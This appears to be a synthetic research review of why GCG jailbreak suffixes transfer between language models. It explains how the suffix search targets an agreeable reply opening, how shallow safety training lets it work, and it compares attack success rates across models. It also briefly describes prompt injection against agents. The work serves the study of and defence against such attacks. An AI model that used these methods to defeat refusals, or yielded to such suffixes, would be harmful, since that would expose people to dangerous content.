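# Do gradient alignment and shared refusal directions explain why jailbreak suffixes transfer between language models?

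## Jailbreak suffixes, transfer and what a geometric explanation claims

A jailbreak suffix is a string of text that, placed after a harmful request, makes a chat model comply instead of refusing. An automated search finds the string, which usually looks like gibberish, using a language model whose weights are public. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found short strings that pushed a language system towards a chosen output whatever text they accompanied. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method behind most of the suffixes studied since, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

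Some suffixes also work on models they were not optimised for, which researchers call transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and then used them to draw forbidden answers from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose internals they could not see. Transfer is puzzling because the models differ in size, in training and even in how they split text into tokens. A geometric account attributes transfer to directions or distances that the models share, either in the space of inputs or in the space of internal activations.

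### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a phrase is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

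The model computes these probabilities by passing the input through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds to this vector an attention term, which brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the output of a small network that processes each token separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, so we can talk about directions in that space and distances between inputs.

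A chat model also wraps the conversation in a template, a set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. At the markers after a request, the model has processed the request and any suffix but has not yet generated any of its response. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the source of refusals at these positions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

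Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text and rarely refuses. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and feedback on which answers are better. The part that teaches refusal is called safety training, and it seems to change mainly how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base versions assign to each token of harmful answers, and found that they differ mainly at the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of cases. Its base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with a short apology. When they started a safety-trained model's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer,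 the share of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the training data, because people do not naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that training usually penalises drift from the original model, which favours a small change at the start of the reply. These measurements come from models with about seven billion parameters. Much larger models may differ, although *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the pattern as a known property of current models.

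### What the search optimises

If the opening decides so much, an attacker does not have to aim at the whole answer. GCG looks for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening probable, one that assents and then repeats the request. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L = −log p(agreeable opening | request + suffix).

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the response because a harmful request has many possible answers, so no single text is the right target, and a full answer would tie the suffix to one request. They made the opening repeat the request because a suffix that changed the subject could also make the model say "sure".

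GCG uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps that look likely to lower this loss, then runs the model on candidates from the shortlist and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It needs these trial runs because a token, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed slightly, so the gradient is only a rough guide to what a swap will do. This weakens the link between a finished suffix and the gradients of the model that produced it.

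The loss contains no term for the rest of the reply or for the models to which the suffix later transfers. Zou and colleagues summed the loss over several open models to find suffixes that transfer, but they did not include the commercial systems.

### Source, target and the counting of successes

The search optimises a suffix on one model, the source, and somebody then tries it on a different model, the target. The suffix transfers if it succeeds on the target.

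Universality, unlike transfer between models, is the success of one suffix on many requests within the same model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma 2 model, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, use "transfer" for both success across requests (intra-model) and success across models (inter-model), and most of their data concern success within one model. A property that makes a suffix universal on Llama may be unrelated to whether the suffix works on Qwen.

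The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered when the suffix is present. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. With a phrase list, even a garbled reply counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten replies to each prompt and had a language model grade every reply from 0 to 1. They call the mean grade the strength of the jailbreak and the highest grade its success, so a prompt with one reply graded 1 and nine graded 0 scores 0.1 on strength and 1 on success. For their best figures, Zou and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked. By that rule, the rate ranged from 2.1% on one commercial model to 86.6%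 on another. These rates are not comparable with those from a paper that uses a stricter rule.

### Three geometric claims

The geometric idea predates chat models and comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognises a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images for every network they studied. Some of these images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or entirely separate training data. In one test on handwritten digits, images altered to defeat one small network fooled a larger one of the same design 6.6% of the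 time, while random noise of greater size never did.

**Models share input gradients.** A model's input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises its loss fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that image networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. If so, any large enough step that goes partly along the gradient raises the loss. On this view, networks that learn the same task also end up with similar weights, so a step that raises one network's loss raises the others' too. Gradient alignment measures how similar two models' input gradients are, as the cosine of the angle between them at the same input.

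The claim is harder to apply to text, because the cosine between two gradients is defined only when they share coordinates. Zou and colleagues could add token gradients directly only across models with the same token vocabulary, yet their suffixes also worked on models with other vocabularies. This does not refute the claim, but anyone defending it has to specify the space in which the gradients align.

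**Models share a refusal direction.** Arditi and colleagues found that, in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in activation space governs refusal. This direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Suffix push is how much adding a suffix lowers a request's activation along this direction. If shared refusal directions explain transfer, a suffix that pushes activations away from refusal in the source model should do the same in the target.

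Two models can share a refusal direction in the sense that the direction plays the same role in each model and a given text moves each model's activations along it in a similar way. The two directions can't be compared directly as vectors, because the models' activations may differ in their number of dimensions and their coordinates have no common meaning.

**Models share the overall layout of their representations.** Representational similarity is the degree to which two models agree on which inputs lie close together. Angell and colleagues measured it with 10,000 harmless prompts by listing each prompt's nearest neighbours in each model and computing how much the two lists overlap. Rotating either model's space doesn't change the result, so the models' coordinates don't need to match. They hypothesize that a jailbreak exploits some flaw in how a model represents text, and that models which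 represent text alike have the same flaws. This is the broadest and vaguest of the claims, since neither the measure nor the supposed flaw is specific to refusal.

One can accept any of these claims without the others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pair of networks. The first turns an input x into activations φ(x) and computes its output with weights w, so that f(x) = w · φ(x). The second applies an invertible matrix to those activations and compensates for it in the weights. The two networks give the same output for every input, so their input gradients are also equal and every attack on the input transfers perfectly. The geometry of their activations can still differ. If the matrix is a rotation, each input keeps its neighbours, but a direction that mattered in the first network points somewhere else in the second. If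 the matrix stretches some axes more than others, the neighbours can change too.

The construction shows that agreement in input gradients is nearly the same as agreement in behaviour, and that attacks on the input can transfer between models whose internal geometries have little in common. It does not directly prove anything about real chat models, because they do not compute identical functions.

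### What would count as explaining transfer

An explanation should predict which suffixes will succeed on which pairs of models before anyone tries them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between fitting the data at hand and succeeding on new data, and ranks success on new data among the most important virtues of an explanation of a neural network. The distinction matters here because geometric measures require choices, such as the layer at which to take activations. Angell and colleagues took theirs four fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. This choice is sensible, but it makes new pairs of models a better test than the original ones.

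Any prediction of transfer must also account for which model the suffix came from. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Gradient alignment at a given input and representational similarity are the same in both directions, so neither alone can explain this difference.

Agreement between two models may predict transfer well only because both have a common cause. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, holds that psychology explains an outcome by specifying how it would have differed had an intervention altered some factor. For transfer, that would mean changing the agreement between two models while holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether transfer changes. Removing the refusal direction inside one model is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the direction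 controls refusal in that model. Holding everything else fixed is hard. Angell and colleagues made two models more similar by training the source on the target's answers to harmless requests, and transfer rose, but such training also makes the two models behave more alike.

An intervention can succeed without revealing the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a randomised trial that shows a drug causes recovery but not how. For a suffix, the mechanism would be the steps in both models by which the added tokens change the activations and the changed activations prevent a refusal.

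Finally, a geometric account has to explain transfer better than its rivals do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two teams gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model on the same task, but the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other. One rival explanation of transfer is shared behaviour, as in the construction by Gupta and colleagues. Another is shallow safety training. If every developer's training leaves the start of the reply vulnerable in the same way, an attack on it might work on many models regardless of their geometry. Finding two models that have equally shallow training but between which suffixes don't transfer would help distinguish this explanation from the geometric one.

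Attention is less clearly a rival explanation to the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues argue that a strong suffix dominates the attention of the last template tokens and crowds out the harmful request. They regard this as a more direct view of the shift away from harmfulness that others have measured in activations. If so, attention and the refusal direction may be part of the same causal chain.

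## How far jailbreak suffixes transfer between models

The first experiments suggested that jailbreak suffixes transfer widely. Later ones covered more models and found that a suffix usually fails on most targets.

### The first results

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes to test transfer. They optimised two of them jointly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chat model. For the third, they added the same two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They optimised each suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tested the suffixes on 388 others. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each commercial model answered.

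| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row overstates what a single suffix does. The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, are also inflated, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Even so, single suffixes clearly transferred to some targets. The choice of source models also mattered. Adding Guanaco raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it on GPT-4.

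Zou and colleagues found that transfer was much stronger to the GPT models and suggested that this may be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the success on GPT-3.5 may come from Vicuna's imitation of ChatGPT and may not extend to unrelated models. They also found that a suffix from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from other sources. That result is an average over several targets, so it doesn't show whether transfer to Claude itself improved.

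Fitting a suffix more closely to the source models did not always improve transfer. In one search, transfer rose while the loss on those models fell, then declined as the loss levelled off. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested transfer among 13 open models. These were two sizes each of Gemma, Guanaco, Llama 2 and Vicuna, two versions of Starling (α and β), and one version each of Koala, MPT and OpenChat. They ran GCG three times on each source model to get three suffixes, then tried every suffix on the same 25 harmful requests that the search had used, taking one reply each time.

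The researchers used Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect harmful content, to classify the replies. They compared its labels with human labels on 256 replies and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some models answer harmful requests even without a suffix, so the researchers reported the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, and set negative values to zero. Each pair of models has 75 replies, so one extra harmful reply adds 1.3 percentage points.

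The next table shows these gains, in percentage points, for eight pairs. It includes each model's own suffixes because a suffix that fails on its source model is unlikely to work on other models.

| Model A | Model B | A's suffixes on A | B's suffixes on B | A's suffixes on B | B's suffixes on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 29.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | 65.3 | 41.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
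| Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | 50.7 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Guanaco 7B | Guanaco 13B | 54.7 | 60.0 | 2.7 | 24.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | Koala 7B | 65.3 | 40.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Starling β | Starling α | 32.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenChat | Starling α | 53.3 | 40.0 | 54.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenChat | Starling β | 53.3 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 58.7 |

Suffixes don't reliably transfer between models of the same family. Those optimised on either of the two Vicuna models work well on that model but almost never on the other size. Transfer from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 7B also fails, but this is weaker evidence because two of the three suffixes optimised on the 13B model drew no harmful reply even from that model.

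Some suffixes transferred unusually well between OpenChat and the Starling models. In three cases, suffixes optimised on one of these models worked better on another than the suffixes optimised on that target itself. The models use the same chat template and the same system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), which might help. But sharing these can't be enough, because suffixes from OpenChat added nothing on Starling β.

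Much of the variation in transfer depends on the target model alone. Meade and colleagues found no source model whose suffixes transferred to either Llama 2 model, but suffixes from almost every source made Koala give more harmful replies. Even suffixes from Llama 2 13B, which barely worked on Llama 2 13B itself, raised Koala's rate of harmful replies by 20.0 percentage points. Without any suffix, Koala already gave harmful replies to 32% of the requests. Many different suffixes may work on a model that refuses so weakly, whether or not it resembles the source model.

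### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

Meade and colleagues distinguish between models by how developers trained them to refuse. Fine-tuning relies on example answers, while preference optimisation relies on feedback about which answers are better. The researchers classify the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models as safety-trained by preference optimisation, but not the other seven.

Suffixes from the source models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues produced average gains close to zero on all six preference-optimised models. The preference-optimised models were also harder to attack directly. At a point in the search where suffixes for several fine-tuned models had gained 40 points or more, those for Llama 2 7B and Starling β had gained nothing.

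Ordinary refusal tests did not reveal this weakness. A Llama 2 base model fine-tuned on answers from Llama 2 Chat gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five sets, while Llama 2 Chat gave none. Yet GCG quickly found suffixes that jailbroke the fine-tuned model, so a model can learn another's refusals without becoming as resistant to suffixes.

The evidence that preference optimisation itself protects a model is weaker. When the researchers trained a small model of 1.3 billion parameters on the same data, once with fine-tuning and once with preference optimisation, the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suspect that the small scale or the data may explain this. Some of the preference-optimised models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make a model misbehave and developers use the results to improve it. There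 are also exceptions among both kinds of model. Starling α is vulnerable to suffixes from Starling β and OpenChat even though it is preference-optimised, and OpenChat, a fine-tuned model, resists most suffixes other than Starling's.

### Reconciling the two studies

Meade and colleagues say their results don't contradict those of Zou and colleagues, part of whose experiment they repeated. With suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco, the older refusal-phrase judge and the best of three suffixes, MPT answered 87.6% of 388 requests, compared with 65.3% in the original study. Llama 2 7B answered none. The other three models in the replication were also sources of the suffixes, so their high rates don't measure transfer. Meade and colleagues conclude that the two studies' results differ mainly because their own study covers a wider range of targets.

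Their figures for GPT-3.5 are also relevant to the suggestion about ChatGPT's outputs. Suffixes from Vicuna 7B alone added only 1.3 points, while those from both Vicuna models added 37.3 and those from the Vicuna and Guanaco models together added 46.7. Training on ChatGPT's outputs is therefore not enough to make a model a good source of transferable suffixes. Starling β was a fairly good source, and its suffixes added 28.0 points. On GPT-4, suffixes from the Vicuna and Guanaco models together added only 1.3 points, far less than Zou and colleagues had found with an earlier version of the model.

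Results on commercial systems are hard to interpret. Meade and colleagues point out that the developer may have patched the model against these suffixes or may filter its inputs and outputs. If a filter blocks a suffix, the suffix's failure is not evidence about the model's geometry.

### How judges, sampling and requests change the rate

Suppose a researcher adds one suffix to ten harmful requests and collects one reply to each. The numbers below are invented, but researchers do see these kinds of replies.

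| Replies | Successes by refusal-phrase check | Successes by judge of harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 refuse with a listed phrase | 0 | 0 |
| 1 refuses in other words | 1 | 0 |
| 2 are garbled | 2 | 0 |
| 2 restate the request without answering | 2 | 0 |
| 2 give the harmful answer | 2 | 2 |
| Attack success rate | 70% | 20% |

The same ten replies give a rate of 70% or 20%, depending on the judge. Now suppose the researcher samples five replies to each request and counts a request as answered if any reply succeeds. If each reply independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K replies is

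1 − (1 − p)^K.

If an attack counts as successful when at least one of K = 5 responses succeeds, the same suffix on the same model has a success rate of about 67% under the harmful-content judge, where each response succeeds with probability p = 0.2, and more than 99% under the phrase check, where p = 0.7.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested GCG on 50 requests with several judges. On Vicuna, it scored 90% under a refusal-phrase check and 34% under a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. Without a suffix, the requests scored 30% and 24%. The suffixes therefore added 60 points under the refusal-phrase check and 10 under the language model.

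They also sampled 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each request with no suffix. Every request produced at least one reply that passed the phrase check, and half produced at least one that the stricter judge counted as harmful. The share was about 42% in an informal reading by hand. A study that allows many tries per request needs to allow as many without the suffix as with it, or it will attribute to the suffix successes that repeated sampling alone can produce.

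Other comparisons of judges had similar results. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging replies by how they begin substantially overestimates attack success compared with having GPT-4o judge their meaning. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels and found large differences in agreement, even between methods that used the same language model.

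The choice of judge can change how strongly suffixes appear to transfer between two models. When Meade and colleagues switched from Llama Guard to the phrase check, the gain from Starling β to GPT-3.5 rose from 28.0 to 54.7 points. The phrase check is lenient and inflates many of the successes in this study, but it added at most one success in 75 replies between the two Llama 2 models, where transfer failed most clearly.

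Measured transfer also depends on the requests. The combined Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes added 62.7 points on MPT for 25 new requests from AdvBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues compiled. For 100 requests from another dataset, Q-Harm, the same suffixes added only 22.3 points, as scored by the same judge. Part of the drop may have little to do with the suffixes. A model that the researchers found to have hardly any safety training gave harmful replies to 76% of AdvBench requests but only 36% of Q-Harm requests, so Q-Harm leaves less room for any attack to succeed.

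*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that aren't comparable. For transfer, the most reliable comparisons are between pairs of models within one study that uses the same requests, judge and number of replies throughout.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 is still far more vulnerable to jailbreak suffixes than newer commercial models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded in 98.3% of attempts on GPT-3.5, but only 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. Allowing several attempts raised the rates only slightly on GPT-4o (to 15%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (to 2%), but raised the rate on Llama 2 from 23.7% to 42%. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a similar gap with a newer search method. A suffix optimised on Vicuna had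 a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low.

An average over target models that includes GPT-3.5 can therefore make transfer look much more common than it is. Averages over source models can also mislead. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on existing suffixes and compared it with an earlier method. It found that the earlier method's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which models had supplied the suffixes.

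The most recent commercial models with clear figures were tested on a related attack, prompt injection. The attacker hides a command in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and tries to make the agent carry it out. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to optimise strings placed around such commands. They optimised the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested transfer only with those that had worked on it. They counted a success when the agent performed the action, which avoided having to judge text.

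Strings optimised to make a model follow hidden commands across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on the source model, 36.0% on a Qwen3 model eight times its size and 22.3% on a much larger Qwen3 reasoning model. Transfer within the Qwen3 family was therefore substantial, unlike in the Vicuna and Llama 2 families. The rate was 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are only indirect evidence about jailbreak suffixes, because following a hidden command is a different failure from answering a harmful request.

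On the available evidence, GCG suffixes rarely transfer to recent commercial models. For harmful requests, no one appears to have measured transfer to the leading commercial models of late 2026. The low rates are also for suffixes optimised on small open models, and suffixes from other models might transfer more often. A different search method might also help, since loosening the search objective can raise transfer.

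Among open models, transfer still varies greatly from pair to pair. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also tested strings placed before the request instead of after it. Those optimised on a DeepSeek model succeeded on 1% of requests for some target models and on 37% or more for others. A small change to one model can also weaken transfer. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes on models before and after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, and found that transfer between the two versions was much weaker than success on the original. This counts against the idea that broad similarity is enough for transfer, because a model and its lightly fine-tuned copy should have a great deal in common.

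### What an account of transfer must explain

Any explanation must be consistent with some transfer overall and strong transfer between certain pairs of models, but not transfer everywhere. If all chat models share shallow safety training, then shallow training does not explain why suffixes from OpenChat work on Starling α but fail on Starling β.

An account based on agreement between models also has to explain more than the simpler prediction that strong suffixes work on weak targets. That prediction already explains much of what Meade and colleagues found, including Koala's vulnerability to suffixes from almost every source and Llama 2's resistance. It may also explain why some suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other. Suffixes from Starling β add 58.7 points on OpenChat and those from OpenChat add nothing on Starling β, but Starling β resists nearly all suffixes from other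 models. The two models could agree closely, with Starling β simply harder to jailbreak. The asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen might have a similar cause.

Starling α is a more promising case for a geometric account. Suffixes from OpenChat and Starling β add about 50 points on it, while those from every other single model add less than 10. That includes Vicuna 7B's suffixes, which are the strongest on their own source model. Neither the strength of the suffixes nor the weakness of the target predicts this difference.

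## The gradient alignment account, in images and in text

If two models have similar input gradients, a researcher can estimate in advance how much an attack on one will affect the other. This makes gradient alignment the most precise of the geometric accounts. The evidence comes from image classifiers and is fairly strong for small models but mixed for large ones. The account is also harder to apply to language models, because a token can't change by a small amount and two models may have no common coordinates in which to compare their gradients.

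### The first-order argument

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the amount of transfer from one approximation. Suppose the source and the target receive the same input, and call their input gradients there g_s and g_t. Over a short distance, the target's loss changes almost linearly. If an attacker changes the input by a small vector d, the target's loss therefore rises by about

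d · g_t.

This is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results.

The attacker can see only the source, so the natural choice is a step in the direction of g_s. A step of length e in that direction is d = e g_s / ‖g_s‖, where ‖g_s‖ is the length of the source's gradient. Substituting this into the dot product gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ e × ‖g_t‖ × cos θ,

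where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would step along g_t instead, and the rise would be e × ‖g_t‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible rise that the attacker still gets by working from the source.

In an example where the input has only two values, model A's loss has the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, and model B's loss has the gradient (2, 0), of length 2. Their dot product is 6, so the cosine is 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6. A step of length 0.5 along A's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which raises A's loss by 2.5 and B's by 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6. A step of the same length along B's gradient is (0.5, 0), which raises B's loss by 1 and A's by 1.5. If each model gives a wrong answer once its loss has risen by 1, the attack transfers from B to A but not from A to B.

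So the account can explain one-way transfer even though the cosine is the same in both directions, provided that it includes the target's sensitivity, ‖g_t‖. It can also accommodate weak targets. If the target's loss must rise by m before the answer changes, transfer requires

cos θ ≥ m / (e × ‖g_t‖).

An attack can transfer with little gradient alignment if the target is very sensitive or already close to a wrong answer. So almost any pattern of successes is compatible with the formula until someone measures the gradients and the distance m.

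The search for a jailbreak suffix lowers the loss on an agreeable opening instead of raising the loss on a correct answer. The step therefore goes against the gradient, and the same formula gives the decrease in the target's loss.

### Small classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines, ranging from linear models to neural networks with two layers of 50 units. They trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, altered test images to fool each source, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each pair, they compared the average cosine between the gradients with the ratio of the error caused by the transferred attack to the error from attacking the target directly. The two quantities rose together, as the formula predicts. Attacks on the two models also changed the images in more similar ways when the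 pair's gradients were better aligned.

The target's sensitivity also mattered. Within each type of classifier, versions that fitted their training data more freely had larger gradients and were easier to fool. This pattern did not hold across types, since one logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

Simpler source models generally produced attacks that transferred better, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. The formula for a single step doesn't predict this. Demontis and colleagues explain it by how much a model's loss varies with the training sample. An attack of many steps ends at a high point of the source model's loss. In a complex model, that point may result from the particular sample the model was trained on, and other models may not share it. A simple model has fewer such points. Something similar may have happened when Zou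 and colleagues optimised a suffix for too long and it transferred less well.

Gradient alignment is undefined for the random forests in this experiment, because a random forest sorts inputs through many decision trees and has no usable gradient. Attacks built on other classifiers still fooled the forests on the digit task with small changes. Demontis and colleagues found the reason by inspecting the trees. One tree classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Transfer therefore does not require gradient alignment, at least when the target is this fragile.

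The experiments also included attacks on the training data instead of the input. Some of these attacks damaged the target more when they were computed on a source model than when they were computed on the target itself. The first-order formula rules this out because the cosine can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues attribute it to the search, which can find better solutions on a smoother source than on the target. This may also explain why Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from OpenChat worked better on Starling α than Starling α's own suffixes did. If the search on Starling α went badly, the size of the transfer overstates how closely the two models agree.

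Another small experiment found an even stronger correlation between gradient alignment and transfer. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, built variants of one digit classifier that differed in where they filtered out noise. They attacked the variant with filters at all three possible points, then tested the altered images on six variants with fewer filters. The correlation between gradient cosine and transfer was between 0.990 and 0.997, depending on the attack.

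That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the six variants fall into two groups, and any two well-separated groups produce a high correlation. The three variants that filtered the input image had cosines of 0.65 to 0.77 with the attacked variant, while the three that didn't had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25. Filtering the input may also affect transfer in ways unrelated to alignment. Still, within the better-aligned group, transfer rose with the cosine for all three attacks, and training pairs of networks to have perpendicular instead of parallel gradients cut median transfer from about 92% to about 17%.

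### Why separate models would have aligned gradients

The formula assumes that the gradients are aligned. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that they align because networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the alignment more specifically to the data.

A feature here is any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the correlation survives when an adversary makes small changes to the input, and non-robust if the adversary can remove or reverse it. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't favor robust features. Faint patterns that people can't see may predict the label well, so networks learn them, and an attacker can alter them without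 visibly changing the picture. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same patterns, and an attack that alters those patterns will then fool both.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed ordinary pictures until a standard network assigned each one to a different class, and then labeled each picture with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

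When the new classes were chosen at random, the visible content of the training pictures carried almost no information about the labels. The new network still reached good accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the small changes must have contained patterns that really do go with the class "cat" and that a second network could learn and use. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them.

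The experiment shows that adversarial changes can carry predictive information, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no predictive features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a later study of robust and non-robust features, argues that the faint patterns are more closely related to visible content than they seem. It used that relation to make effective attacks that steered other networks to a chosen class.

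If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is the same weighted sum of the features' gradients, so shared features help align two models' gradients. Suppose the source and the target share one feature, which contributes a component of length 1 to each gradient. Each model also has private features, which contribute a component of length 3 at right angles to everything else. Each gradient then has length √(1 + 9) = √10, and the dot product of the two is 1, so the cosine is 1/10. The cosine can therefore be small even when the models share a real weakness.

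The same arithmetic shows why attackers combine sources. Adding four such source gradients gives a shared component of length 4 and a private component of length only 6, because the private components point in different directions. The cosine with the target rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. With more sources it approaches only 0.32, because the sources lack the target's private features.

Extending this explanation to language models requires assuming that a gibberish suffix contains patterns that predict compliance in several models' training data. The image networks learned from labelled pictures of the same classes. Chat models are trained on much of the same public text, but whether they refuse depends on later training that differs between developers.

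### Large image networks

Gradients align much less between large networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For most images, the cosine between any two networks' gradients was close to 0. Even so, images altered to fool one network also fooled another 61 to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Three of the networks came from one family, but images altered to fool one of them didn't reliably fool the other two more often than they fooled networks outside the family.

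*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a standard attack combining six source networks, the average cosine was 0.185 among the sources and 0.024 between the sources and unseen targets. This gap may be an artefact of how the first average was calculated, rather than evidence that alignment mostly disappears outside the set of sources. If the 0.185 average includes each network paired with itself, where the cosine is 1, those six pairs out of 36 contribute 0.167 of it. The remaining pairs would then average about 0.022, no higher than the figure for unseen targets.

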